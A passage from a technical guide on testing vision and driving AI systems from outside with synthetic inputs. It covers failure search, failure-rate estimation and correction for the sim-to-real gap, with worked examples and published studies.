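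The researchers trained their own networks to detect masses and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random image with a mass higher than a random image without one. The AUC rose with the size and density of the mass. In most cases it was lowest in dense breasts and highest in fatty ones, as in clinical practice. Performance dropped at lower doses according to the abstract, but the effect was minimal according to the results section. A network trained on 410 real mammograms did worse on the simulated images overall but showed similar trends.

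Each combination had only 50 test images. If half of them contain a mass, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12, so a small difference between two combinations could easily be due to chance. The consistent trends across sizes and densities are stronger evidence.

The comparison between breast densities has a further problem, because other factors change too. To match real patients, the researchers made dense breasts smaller and compressed them to 3.5 cm, compared with 6 cm for fatty ones. They also used a slightly higher X-ray voltage for the two denser classes. The results therefore measure how the networks perform on typical patients of each class, but they don't measure how much of the difference comes from the tissue alone. Isolating the effect of the tissue would require dense and fatty breasts of the same size and thickness, and some of these would be unlike most patients.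 The simulator can change the size or density of the mass within the same breast, so those comparisons don't have this problem.

The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has listed M-SYNTH since July 2024 as a tool for comparing mammography AI, with a warning that it can't fully replace data from real patients. Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025), in *T-SYNTH*, extended the method to tomosynthesis, which builds a partly three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. On their 9,000 images, the networks again detected larger and denser masses better and did worse in dense breasts. They argue that the balanced design shows these factors are the causes. That claim is reasonable for the size and density of the masses but too strong for breast density, because the denser breasts in their set are again smaller. The FDA now lists T-SYNTH too, with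 the same warning. Both teams tested only networks they had trained themselves, so their results don't apply directly to a mammography product on sale.

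## Searching for inputs that cause failures

Matched pairs work well when a tester already suspects a factor. Finding failures that nobody suspects is harder, because there are far more scenes than anyone can try. If the night street has five scene parameters with ten values each, it has 100,000 possible stimuli, but an outside tester who pays for each image may be able to send only 2,000. Real parameter spaces are often larger. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), a pedestrian steps out between two cars. The colours alone, with five options for each of the scene's five cars and for the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, make 78,125 combinations.

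A cleverer method than random sampling is most useful when failures are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 stimuli cause a failure, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 of them, so the tester hardly needs a cleverer method. If only 50 do, the sample will contain one on average, and there is a 36% chance that it will contain none.

### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims. Falsification means finding any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing scene s with the highest P(s). Failure probability estimation means estimating the overall failure rate, which requires different sampling methods.

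Falsification and the search for the most likely failure can give very different answers. Falsification might return a pedestrian in black, 78 m away in thick fog, which is enough to prove that the detector has a fault. The most likely failure might be a pedestrian in a navy jacket, 45 m away on a clear night, which gives a customer a much better idea of what to expect.

### The search loop

Most search methods repeat the same steps:

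1. Propose values for the scene parameters s.
2. Make the stimulus g(s).
3. Send it to the system and record the output.
4. Compute a score c(s) that falls as the system gets closer to failing, and is below a threshold ε when it fails.
5. Use the scores so far to choose the next s.

For the pedestrian detector, c(s) can be the overlap between the true box and the returned box, with ε = 0.5. Random sampling draws each scene without using earlier scores. The other methods differ mainly in the last step.

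Evolutionary search keeps a group of scenes and makes new ones from those with the best scores. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a driving system brakes for a crossing pedestrian. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how close the car is when the pedestrian starts to walk. The program starts with 20 scenes spread across the permitted ranges and picks parents, favouring those that came closest to a crash. It then mixes the parents' values and changes some slightly. If one parent has a fast car and the other has a pedestrian who starts walking when the car is close, a new scene may have both. The program runs the new scenes, selects which ones to keep, and repeats until time runs out.

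Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to predict the scores of scenes that the tester hasn't tried. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar scenes have similar scores. It gives each prediction an uncertainty that grows with distance from the scenes already tested. The tester next queries the scene whose score could plausibly be lowest, either because the prediction is low or because the uncertainty is high.

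### Six queries to the pedestrian detector

Suppose the pedestrian stands 40 m away and the tester varies only the position of one street lamp, in steps of 10 m from 0 to 80 m. Before the first query, the model predicts an overlap of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between the overlaps at two positions d metres apart is exp(−d/40). The tester first tries the lamp at 0, 40 and 80 m and measures overlaps of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.84.

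The position at 20 m is halfway between two tested ones. With r = exp(−20/40) = 0.607, the model gives

prediction = 0.8 + r / (1 + r²) × [(0.80 − 0.8) + (0.68 − 0.8)] = 0.747

uncertainty = 0.2 × √((1 − r²) / (1 + r²)) = 0.136.

The tester subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction, which gives 0.475, and does the same for every other untested position. The lowest value is at 20 m, so the lamp goes there next. After each result, the tester updates the model and repeats the calculation:

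| Query | Lamp | Predicted overlap | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 m | 0.747 | 0.136 | 0.475 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 50 m | 0.725 | 0.119 | 0.487 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 60 m | 0.571 | 0.113 | 0.345 | No box |

The fifth query, with the lamp 10 m behind the pedestrian, finds a failure, and the sixth finds a worse one nearby. The tester could have tried all nine positions. With five parameters, trying every combination is impossible, but the same calculation still works. However, Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many queries.

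### Failures that develop over time

Testing with video or in a closed loop also requires choosing what happens at each moment. If a simulated pedestrian can speed up, slow down or keep the same speed at each fifth of a second, a ten-second scene has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible versions. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose each move based on what has happened so far, instead of choosing the whole sequence at once.

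In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the system's surroundings and searches for likely ways to make the system fail. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the move it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure. Because the logarithms add up, the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. Three moves with a probability of 0.1 each lower the total by 6.9, while a single move with a probability of 0.0001 lowers it by 9.2. If both cause a crash, the program learns to choose the three slightly unusual moves over the single very unlikely one. The method can need many simulations. It usually reads the state of the simulator, which the tester controls, but Corso and colleagues describe a version that needs only the earlier moves.

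### What black-box access costs

A tester with access to the weights can compute gradients to find which way to change an input. A black-box tester who receives confidence scores can estimate that direction by changing each of the five parameters slightly and measuring the effect. Each step takes six queries, so 2,000 queries allow 333 steps.

Many products don't return confidence scores. Suppose a detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls from 0.95 at 20 m to 0.55 at 60 m, and the service returns every box that scores above 0.5 but leaves out the score. The pedestrian is detected at every distance in this range, so the output doesn't show that the search is getting closer to a failure.

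Box overlap is one substitute, although a detector may draw perfect boxes right up to the point where it loses the pedestrian. Another is the distance at which detection begins. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 10 m but not at 80 m, the tester can try 45 m and keep halving the interval. Seven queries between those two distances locate the limit to within a metre, provided that detection doesn't flicker on and off with distance. This gives the search a numerical score, but each score takes nine queries, including the two at the ends, so a budget of 2,000 queries yields only about 220 scores. When testing a car, the tester can use the smallest gap between the car and the dummy.

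A search can also use the pass-or-fail answers directly. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process that predicts the probability of failure for every scene. The method chooses queries by three rules: explore scenes where its predictions are uncertain, refine the boundary where the predicted probability is about 0.5, and sample from the region where it predicts failures. The first two rules favour common scenes at the start, but less so as the search goes on. The paper applies the method to a neural network that finds runways in images, varying the aircraft's glide angle and its distance from the runway.

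In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019), Spieker and Gotlieb used pass-or-fail answers to choose between ways of altering a photograph. Their program, a contextual bandit, takes a photograph and picks one of seven alterations, such as blurring, rotating or inverting the colours. It earns one point if the system's answer gets worse or changes. It gradually favours the alterations that have worked on similar photographs, but chooses at random 10% of the time so that it keeps learning about the others.

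### Guided search against random sampling

Guided search usually finds more failures than random sampling with the same number of queries, but the advantage varies a lot. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, started with simulated drives that had ended without a collision. Their program, Foresee, looks for near misses in the recorded positions and speeds, then reruns the ten seconds around each one with a small change, such as a different model of car in the other lane. The random version reruns ten seconds from anywhere in the drive. The table converts their results, and those of Spieker and Gotlieb, into failures per 100 queries:

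| System under test | Queries per method | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, a driving system | 1,116 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| TransFuser, a driving system | 695 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Image classifier | 10,000 | 27 | 46 |

Naziri and Stocco describe Foresee's advantage on TransFuser as very small. Even on InterFuser, Foresee missed most of the collisions. It found 94, while rerunning every part of the drives found 233, although the full rerun took 66.5 hours instead of 6.4 and some of the collisions may be near-duplicates.

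With very few queries, random sampling does much worse. *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports a search through 12,016 candidate inputs with a budget of 64 queries. Random sampling found an input scoring above the chosen failure threshold in 10.9% of runs, a standard Bayesian method in 40.6%, and the paper's method in 54.7%. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. The best score in each run averaged 1.51 for random sampling and 1.57 for the paper's method, a difference of 4%. All these figures measure how well each search works, not how often the system fails in use.

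Time can limit a search more than the number of queries does. Sorokin and colleagues saved time by running a scene in a fast, crude simulator whenever they expected the result to match that of a detailed one. Their search found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as one that used only the detailed simulator. The method is less helpful for testing perception, because their fast simulators bypass the perception software.

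### Many failures or one failure many times

A search that finds one failure tends to stay near it, so its raw failure count can be misleading. In one experiment in *DreamTest* (2026), an evolutionary search found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 were exact replays of earlier ones and the other 3.8 represented about one kind of behaviour. Using the same predictive model only to rank candidate inputs found 12.2 different failures of about five kinds.

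Foresee has a milder form of the problem. Naziri and Stocco say it found more varied failures than random sampling, but 74% of its collisions were side-on, compared with 63% for random sampling.

One remedy is to exclude the region around each failure and restart the search elsewhere, as Zhong and colleagues describe for a Bayesian search at a crossing with a hidden pedestrian. Another is to divide the scenes into cells by features such as road shape and speed, and count the cells that contain a failure.

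The score also affects which faults the search finds. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, ran two existing search tools on a modular driving system. Perception alone caused only 9 of the 98 failures one tool found and 6 of the 265 the other found. When the score rewarded perception errors directly, their search found 55 failures caused by perception, while the best of three other methods, including random sampling, found 18. Their method reads the output of every module, which an outsider usually can't do. But an outsider who can choose the score should prefer one based on detection to one based on collisions.

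### Turning failures into a condition

A one-sentence description of when the detector fails is more useful to a customer than a list of failing scenes. To write it, the tester needs the scenes that passed as well as those that failed. Suppose the detector fails in 40 of 400 random scenes, and 30 of these failures are among the 36 scenes with a dark coat more than 50 m away. The condition "dark coat beyond 50 m" then covers 75% of the failures, and the detector fails in 83% of the scenes that meet it. Both figures are probably too high, because the tester chose the condition to fit these scenes. Testing 50 new scenes that meet the condition would give a fairer estimate of the 83% failure rate.

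Software can search for conditions that cause failures. Corso and colleagues describe an evolutionary search over short logical statements about a scene, which gives better scores to statements that reliably lead to failure. *Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) groups simulated crashes by the vehicles' paths and finds 54 categories.

Some failures are hard to describe with a few measurements. Naziri and Stocco trained a program to predict collisions from the closest distance, the relative speed and the time left before impact. In four of five types of traffic situation, it flagged 64% to 86% of the encounters that led to a collision. But across all five types, only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged led to one.

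### How much of the space has been tested

If a search finds no failures, the tester has to judge whether it covered enough of the possible inputs. White-box testers can check which parts of the network their inputs activated, but outsiders can measure only how well their queries cover the space of input parameters.

In the example with 100,000 stimuli, 2,000 queries cover at most 2% of the full combinations, but they cover combinations of two or three parameters much better. Any two parameters have 100 pairs of values, and 2,000 random scenes will almost certainly include every pair. Any three have 1,000 combinations, of which a random sample of that size misses about 14%. The queries will therefore almost certainly reveal a fault that requires only a dark coat and a distant pedestrian, but probably not one that requires specific values of all five parameters.

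Corso and colleagues give two measures for parameters that vary continuously. Dispersion is the farthest a scene can be from the nearest tested one. In the street-lamp example it is 10 m, because the largest gap between tested positions is 20 m. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the queries and its share of the space. If half the queries fall in a tenth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.4. Neither measure accounts for parameters that the tester left out, such as umbrellas.

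### Freak cases

A search program rewarded for causing failures will favor the scenes that cause them most easily, even if those scenes never occur in practice. Spieker and Gotlieb's most effective alteration for the image classifier was turning the picture upside down, which made the classifier mislabel 51% of the photographs and 75% of those showing cars. Upside-down pictures might matter for a phone app, but they hardly matter for a camera fixed behind a windscreen.

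The simplest defence is to limit the inputs the search can generate. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that testers usually choose the parameters themselves instead of taking them from crash records. The limits are therefore only as good as the testers' judgement. Combinations of values need limits as well as single values, because heavy rain and dry asphalt are both plausible but don't occur together for long. Movement also needs limits. *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) describes a search that draws the pedestrian's movements from realistic distributions, so that the path is smooth and physically possible.

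Guided search can keep its advantage even when the number of tests is limited and only some failures count. *Dynasto* (2026) counted only valid and distinct failures within 4,000 simulated tests, and evolutionary search still clearly beat random sampling.

Testers can also give higher rewards for failures caused by smaller changes. In a second experiment, Spieker and Gotlieb gave 10,000 points for a failure after a rotation of 5 degrees and halved the reward for every further 5 degrees. They found that a rotation of about 10 degrees, which a loose camera mount could easily cause, changed the classifier's answer for more than a tenth of the photographs.

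A search for the most likely failure builds plausibility into the score itself. Corso and colleagues give this version:

c′(s) = c(s) if the system passes, and −P(s) if it fails.

If ε is positive, every failure scores lower than every pass, and common failures score lowest. The search therefore looks first for any failure, then for more common ones. An outsider seldom knows P(s), but a rough estimate may be enough to tell that an unlit street is more common than a street with fog, snow and a low sun.

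An unusual failure can also lead the tester to a more ordinary one. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in black who is crouching in front of a bright lamp, 78 m away in fog. The tester sets one parameter at a time to a typical value and keeps the change if the detector still fails. After five queries, the scene may contain a person in black walking upright in front of the lamp, 40 m away in clear air.

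## Estimating how often the system fails

A search can show that a detector fails, but a customer also needs to know how often it will fail in use. The simplest way to estimate this is to pick scenes at random from the operational distribution, test the detector on each one, and count the failures. Suppose a tester does this with 3,000 independent scenes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that all 3,000 tests pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000 and smaller when p is higher. The tester can therefore give 1 in 1,000 as an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

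For n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 tests raises it from 0.1% to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. Corso and colleagues also give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1 but is much looser. After 3,000 clean tests, it gives a bound of only 2.5%, and a tester would need 1.8 million clean tests to reach 1 in 1,000. They also describe a Bayesian version, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each test. If that initial belief treats all rates as equally likely, the bound after 3,000 clean tests is again almost exactly 1 in 1,000.

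The bound holds only if the scenes are independent, each kind of scene is as common in the test as in use, the system doesn't change during the test, and the oracle catches every failure. If the oracle catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2 in 1,000. Restarting the test after a failure also invalidates the bound. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester discards every series of 3,000 scenes that contains a failure, the chance of getting at least one clean series in 14 attempts is better than even. The bound also applies only to synthetic scenes, and the detector may do worse on real ones.

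### Weighting each condition by how common it is

Testers often show rare conditions far more often than they occur, because otherwise they would learn little about them. Suppose thick fog makes up 0.1% of use, but half of 10,000 stimuli show it:

| Condition | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 0.1% | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
| Ordinary weather | 99.9% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

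The detector fails in 405 of the 10,000 tests, or 4.05%. Weighting each condition by its share of use, as with the unlit streets earlier, gives

0.001 × 8% + 0.999 × 0.1% = 0.11%.

The unweighted rate is more than 37 times too high. The weighted rate is less certain than you might expect from 405 failures, because most of it comes from the five failures in ordinary weather. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.24%. If the tester wanted only the overall rate, putting about 85 of the 10,000 tests in fog would give the most precise estimate. The even split is better for learning how fog affects the detector.

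### Importance sampling

Distance and brightness vary continuously, so scenes don't always fall into two neat groups. Importance sampling gives each scene its own weight. If Q(s) is how often the tester's program generates scene s, the estimate from N scenes is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ [P(sᵢ) / Q(sᵢ)] × Fᵢ,

where Fᵢ is 1 if the system fails on scene i and 0 if it passes. In the fog example, each foggy scene has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The formula gives (400 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998) / 10,000, which is 0.11% again.

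Corso and colleagues show that the ideal Q would generate only failing scenes, in proportion to how common they are. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single test would give the exact answer, but the tester would have to know the failure rate already. The cross-entropy method gets closer to this ideal over several rounds. The tester generates scenes from a first guess at Q, picks out the failures, and uses the weights to fit a new Q to them. If nothing fails in the first round, the tester can temporarily count the worst tenth of the results as failures and tighten the standard in later rounds.

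Testing rare scenes separately can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if failures occur only in those scenes. Suppose the detector fails in 8% of foggy scenes and never in ordinary weather, so its true overall failure rate is 0.008%. The 5,000 foggy tests measure this rate to within about 10% of its value, while random sampling would need about 5.4 million tests for the same precision. But the tester doesn't know that the detector never fails in ordinary weather. After 5,000 tests there without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary weather is still 0.06%, more than seven times the estimated overall rate.

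A poor choice of Q can make the estimate worse than one from random sampling. If a scene makes up 1% of use but only 0.01% of the tests, its weight is 100. One failure on it in 10,000 tests adds a full percentage point to the estimate, and if the program does not generate that scene during testing, the estimate is too low. Taking a tenth of the scenes from P itself limits this problem by keeping every weight at or below 10. Weighting cannot correct for scenes that the program never generates.

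Wrong frequencies are harder to notice because they don't widen the confidence interval. If fog actually makes up 5% of this customer's use, the failure rate is 0.50% instead of 0.11%, and running more tests with the old weights only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. An outside tester who doesn't know the frequencies should publish the failure rate for each condition, so customers in foggy places can apply their own weights.

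Failures found by a search usually have no usable weights, because the program chooses each scene based on earlier results and the tester can't calculate how likely it was to choose that scene. Dividing failures by queries therefore reflects the search more than the system, which is why guided and random searches gave such different figures for InterFuser. The tester can still use the failures to design a Q that generates many similar scenes, then estimate the failure rate from new scenes generated independently from that Q.

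### Why 10,000 video frames can be worth 200 tests

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. Suppose a tester renders 100 scenes with 100 frames each, and the results for any two frames of the same scene have a correlation of 0.5. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of all frames, then when it misses one in a given frame, it has a 51% chance of missing one in any other given frame of that scene.

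With m frames per scene and a correlation of r, the number of independent tests that would give the same precision is

total frames / (1 + (m − 1) r) = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 198.

If the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame, a tester who treats the frames as independent will report an upper bound of 0.03%. With 198 effective tests, the bound is about 1.5%. Spreading the same 10,000 frames over more scenes helps a great deal:

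| Scenes | Frames per scene | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,818 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 6,667 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Longer videos hardly help, because at this correlation a scene is never worth more than two tests, however many frames it has.

Using a single correlation is a simplification, because neighbouring frames are more alike than frames several seconds apart. The tester can avoid this simplification by calculating the share of frames with a miss in each scene and treating the 100 shares as the data.

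The rate per frame can also hide how dangerous the misses are. One detector might miss every pedestrian in every tenth frame, while another misses one pedestrian in ten for the whole video. Both have a 10% miss rate per frame, but the second is more dangerous. A car can easily track a pedestrian through one missed frame, but it can't brake for someone it never detects. A count of pedestrians missed for, say, a full second would help show this difference.

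### Correcting synthetic results with a few real tests

So far, every estimate has been for synthetic scenes. The tester can correct it with a small number of real tests if each one has a synthetic copy. Suppose the tester photographs 200 street scenes chosen at random from those where the detector will work, and renders a copy of each. The detector processes both versions:

| | Fails on the copy | Passes on the copy |
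|---|---|---|
| Fails on the photograph | 12 | 8 |
| Passes on the photograph | 2 | 178 |

If a system fails on 10% of a set of photographs and 7% of their synthetic copies, the copies understate its failure rate by 3 percentage points. If it then fails on 7.5% of another 20,000 synthetic scenes, adding those 3 points gives a corrected estimate of 10.5%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few real measurements. The basic estimate is older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. With n pairs and N further synthetic tests, its variance is

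V(real − synthetic) / n + V(synthetic) / N,

where V(real − synthetic) is the variance of the difference within a pair. In the example, this variance is 10/200 − (6/200)² = 0.049, or about 0.05, and the variance of the synthetic results is 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.069. The standard errors are

photographs alone: √(0.09 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points

with synthetic tests: √(0.049 / 200 + 0.069 / 20,000) = 1.6 percentage points.

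Without synthetic tests, the tester would need about 360 photographs to reach a standard error of 1.6 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs, so making more synthetic scenes has little effect. Even with 2,000 synthetic scenes, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

The correction requires the paired scenes and the 20,000 others to come from the same distribution. The tester must also finish the renderer before looking at the pairs, because adjusting the renderer until the 200 copies match their photographs would make the difference look smaller than it is in the other scenes.

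### When pairing gains nothing

Adding synthetic tests helps only if the difference within pairs varies less than the real results do. In this example, the gain disappears once the two results disagree in about 18 of the 200 pairs, compared with 10 in the table. If failures on the copies were unrelated to failures on the photographs, about 31 pairs would disagree, the standard error would rise to 2.8 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the synthetic results.

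A related method, control variates, gives the synthetic results a weight b:

estimate = real rate on the pairs + b × (synthetic rate on the other scenes − synthetic rate on the pairs).

Setting b to 1 gives the earlier estimate, and setting it to 0 uses only the photographs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best b the variance is

[V(real) / n] × (1 − ρ² N / (N + n)),

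where ρ is the correlation between the real and synthetic results. In the table ρ is 0.69, the best b is 0.81, and the standard error falls only slightly, from 1.58 to 1.54 points. The weight is more useful when the correlation is low. At 0.3, it still reduces the variance by about 9%, while a weight of 1 would usually increase it.

According to this formula, adding synthetic tests can never make the estimate worse, but the tester has to estimate b from the same few pairs, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and a very large number of synthetic results, the method beats real tests alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.24 for 20.

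Using the same pairs to choose b and to calculate the uncertainty can also make the interval too narrow. In an experiment with protein data, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labelled examples, less often than intervals from the labelled data alone. The remedy is to choose b on one half of the pairs, calculate the estimate on the other half, swap the halves, and average the two results. This raises the minimum correlation for 20 pairs to 0.35.

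### Savings on cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives, and they compared the car's distance to the nearest vehicle in each drive with the same distance in the rebuilt version. They also tested the method on a four-legged robot, measuring how closely the robot followed speed commands.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested two control programs for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and other objects. One was trained only on a tomato, and the other was based on π0, a general-purpose robot model. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects, each from a single photograph, and scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

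| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
| Arm, tomato program | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Arm, π0, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

At intersections, 138 real drives combined with 781 simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given. With only 781 simulated drives, even a perfect simulator could have lowered the variance by no more than 85%. But this case was unusually easy, because the simulator rebuilt the same drives that supplied the real measurements, using the same driving software. The result also concerns an average distance, and the simulator may be worse at predicting rare failures.

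The correlation for the four-legged robot is almost exactly at Mani and colleagues' minimum for 200 pairs, so the lack of a gain is unsurprising. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

The two π0 results show how much the correlation depends on which scenes the tester includes. One of the four starting positions was harder than the others in reality and in simulation. With that position excluded, the simulator could no longer predict which attempts would go better. A pedestrian test that mixes day and night could have the same problem. The correlation might be high because the renderer correctly makes night scenes harder, even if it doesn't help predict which night scenes cause a miss.

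To make the pairs agree more closely, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both versions and averaged 20 simulated attempts, moving the object slightly each time. Their confidence intervals are valid for small samples, provided that the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. Their experiment met this condition only roughly, because the additional simulated objects came from an online library that the researchers had filtered to resemble the real ones. Control variates have no such guarantee. When the researchers used one simulator setting as a stand-in for reality, the control-variate intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as the number of simulations grew.

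*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to robot arms but makes the synthetic copies with Gaussian splatting. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use imaginary bets on the results of real tests. If a proposed average score is correct and the bets are fair at that score, no betting strategy has more than a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. A tester can therefore reject any score at which their strategy does so. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) add simulators to a version of this betting method that remains valid whenever the tester stops. This would let a tester check the interval after every expensive real test, although their published demonstration uses only artificial data.

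### Rare failures still need many real tests

These reductions in real testing apply to scores that vary widely from one test to the next. When failures are rare, a small set of pairs may contain none. If the detector passes on all 200 photographs and all 200 copies, every difference within a pair is zero, so the variance formula gives the correction a variance of zero. But the detector could still fail on up to 1.5% of real scenes while passing on their copies, and another 20,000 synthetic passes wouldn't lower that limit. To show that the real failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester still needs about 3,000 real tests without a failure, or separate evidence that the detector behaves the same way on real and synthetic scenes.

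## Whether results on synthetic inputs hold in the real world

The 200 invented pairs in the previous section show two ways a synthetic test can mislead. Two of the 14 failures on synthetic copies were false alarms, because the detector found the pedestrian in the matching photograph. Another eight pairs gave false confidence, because the detector found the pedestrian in the copy but missed the same person in the photograph.

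The false alarms make up 14% of the reported failures, and engineers may waste time trying to fix them. Only 4% of the 186 passes are wrong, but this means the synthetic test missed 40% of the 20 real failures.

False alarms are much easier to catch than wrong passes. The tester can restage the 14 failures in front of a real camera and see which ones recur. To find the eight wrong passes, the tester has to search all 186 scenes that passed. A random sample of 50 would contain about two of them, with an 8% chance of containing none. It makes sense to start with the scenes where the detector's confidence was just above the cut-off.

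Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, recommend reporting false confidence and false alarms separately. If false confidence is more serious, they suggest a stricter pass mark in simulation, although this produces more false alarms. They would leave a verdict open when a plausible difference between simulation and reality could reverse it. Suppose a service returns every box with a confidence above 0.5, and its confidence typically differs by 0.08 between a photograph and its synthetic copy. A score of 0.53 on a copy is then too close to the cut-off to count as a pass, and the tester should check that scene with a real camera.

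### Four meanings of a faithful input

A tester who calls synthetic images faithful may mean that they look real, that the system gives the same outputs for them as for the real scenes, that competing systems rank in the same order on them as on real images, or that the system relies on the same evidence in synthetic and real images. Synthetic images can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

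A rendered night street may look real to people but lack the faint noise that a real camera adds in the dark. Detectors can react to noise that people don't notice, as YOLOv4 did in an earlier example, so their output may differ from what they would produce on a real street. An image that looks fake to people can also produce the same output as a real one. For example, a detector may draw the same box around a crude grey figure on an empty road as around a real pedestrian.

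Similar error rates and the same ranking are also separate achievements. Suppose a customer compares three detectors on photographs and on the output of two renderers:

| Detector | Misses on photographs | Misses with renderer 1 | Misses with renderer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| B | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| C | 9% | 27% | 8% |

Renderer 1 makes every detector look at least three times as bad as it is, but a customer who uses its results to pick the best detector will still correctly choose A. The same customer would choose B, a worse detector, using Renderer 2's results, even though those are never off by more than two percentage points.

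The fourth standard is that the system should rely on the same evidence in a photograph and in its synthetic copy. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.80 in both. Covering the legs lowers the confidence to 0.40 in the photograph but only to 0.75 in the copy, while covering the shadow on the road lowers it much more in the copy than in the photograph. The detector is relying on something about the rendered shadow, perhaps its unusually sharp edge. If the tester then renders the scene under an overcast sky, the shadow disappears and the detector may miss the pedestrian. That miss would be a false alarm caused by the rendering, even though the detector gave the original photograph and its copy the same confidence.

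### What researchers on automated driving measure

Lambertenghi and Stocco, who led the road tests of 72 disturbances described earlier, worked with two colleagues to survey research on the reality gap in automated driving. They selected 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 from 4,195 search results. Of these, 103 try only to reduce the gap, 56 only measure it, and 76 do both. Perception is the most common subject, with 84 studies on it alone.

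Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into families. Four of them bear on whether a test result carries over:

| What the study compares | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as detection accuracy | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use measures from at least two of these families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. The totals imply that 140 studies use exactly one and 34 use none.

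A difference between synthetic and real images affects a test result only if it changes what the system detects, which then changes how the car drives enough to turn a pass into a failure. A study that measures only the images can't show whether these later changes occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better-looking images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the verdict if the car was about to brake too late anyway. Even a study that uses several families of measures may not connect them, and the mapping doesn't include a count of the studies that do.

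Of the 103 studies that only try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, 15 have no substantive evaluation of whether they succeeded. Across all 235 studies, the most common method is a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, which 132 use. But the real side of the comparison is often a recording. Only 50 studies include experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware and also have real content for the scene, the sensing and the control of the car.

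The mapping offers little to someone who wants to test a finished product from outside. Thirty-seven of the studies tested a full driving system, and only one of those systems was a black box or had an undisclosed design. Peer-reviewed work therefore reveals little about whether the gap is larger or smaller for commercial systems. Companies may have measured it privately, and the mapping leaves out industrial reports.

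### Ranking face recognition models without real faces

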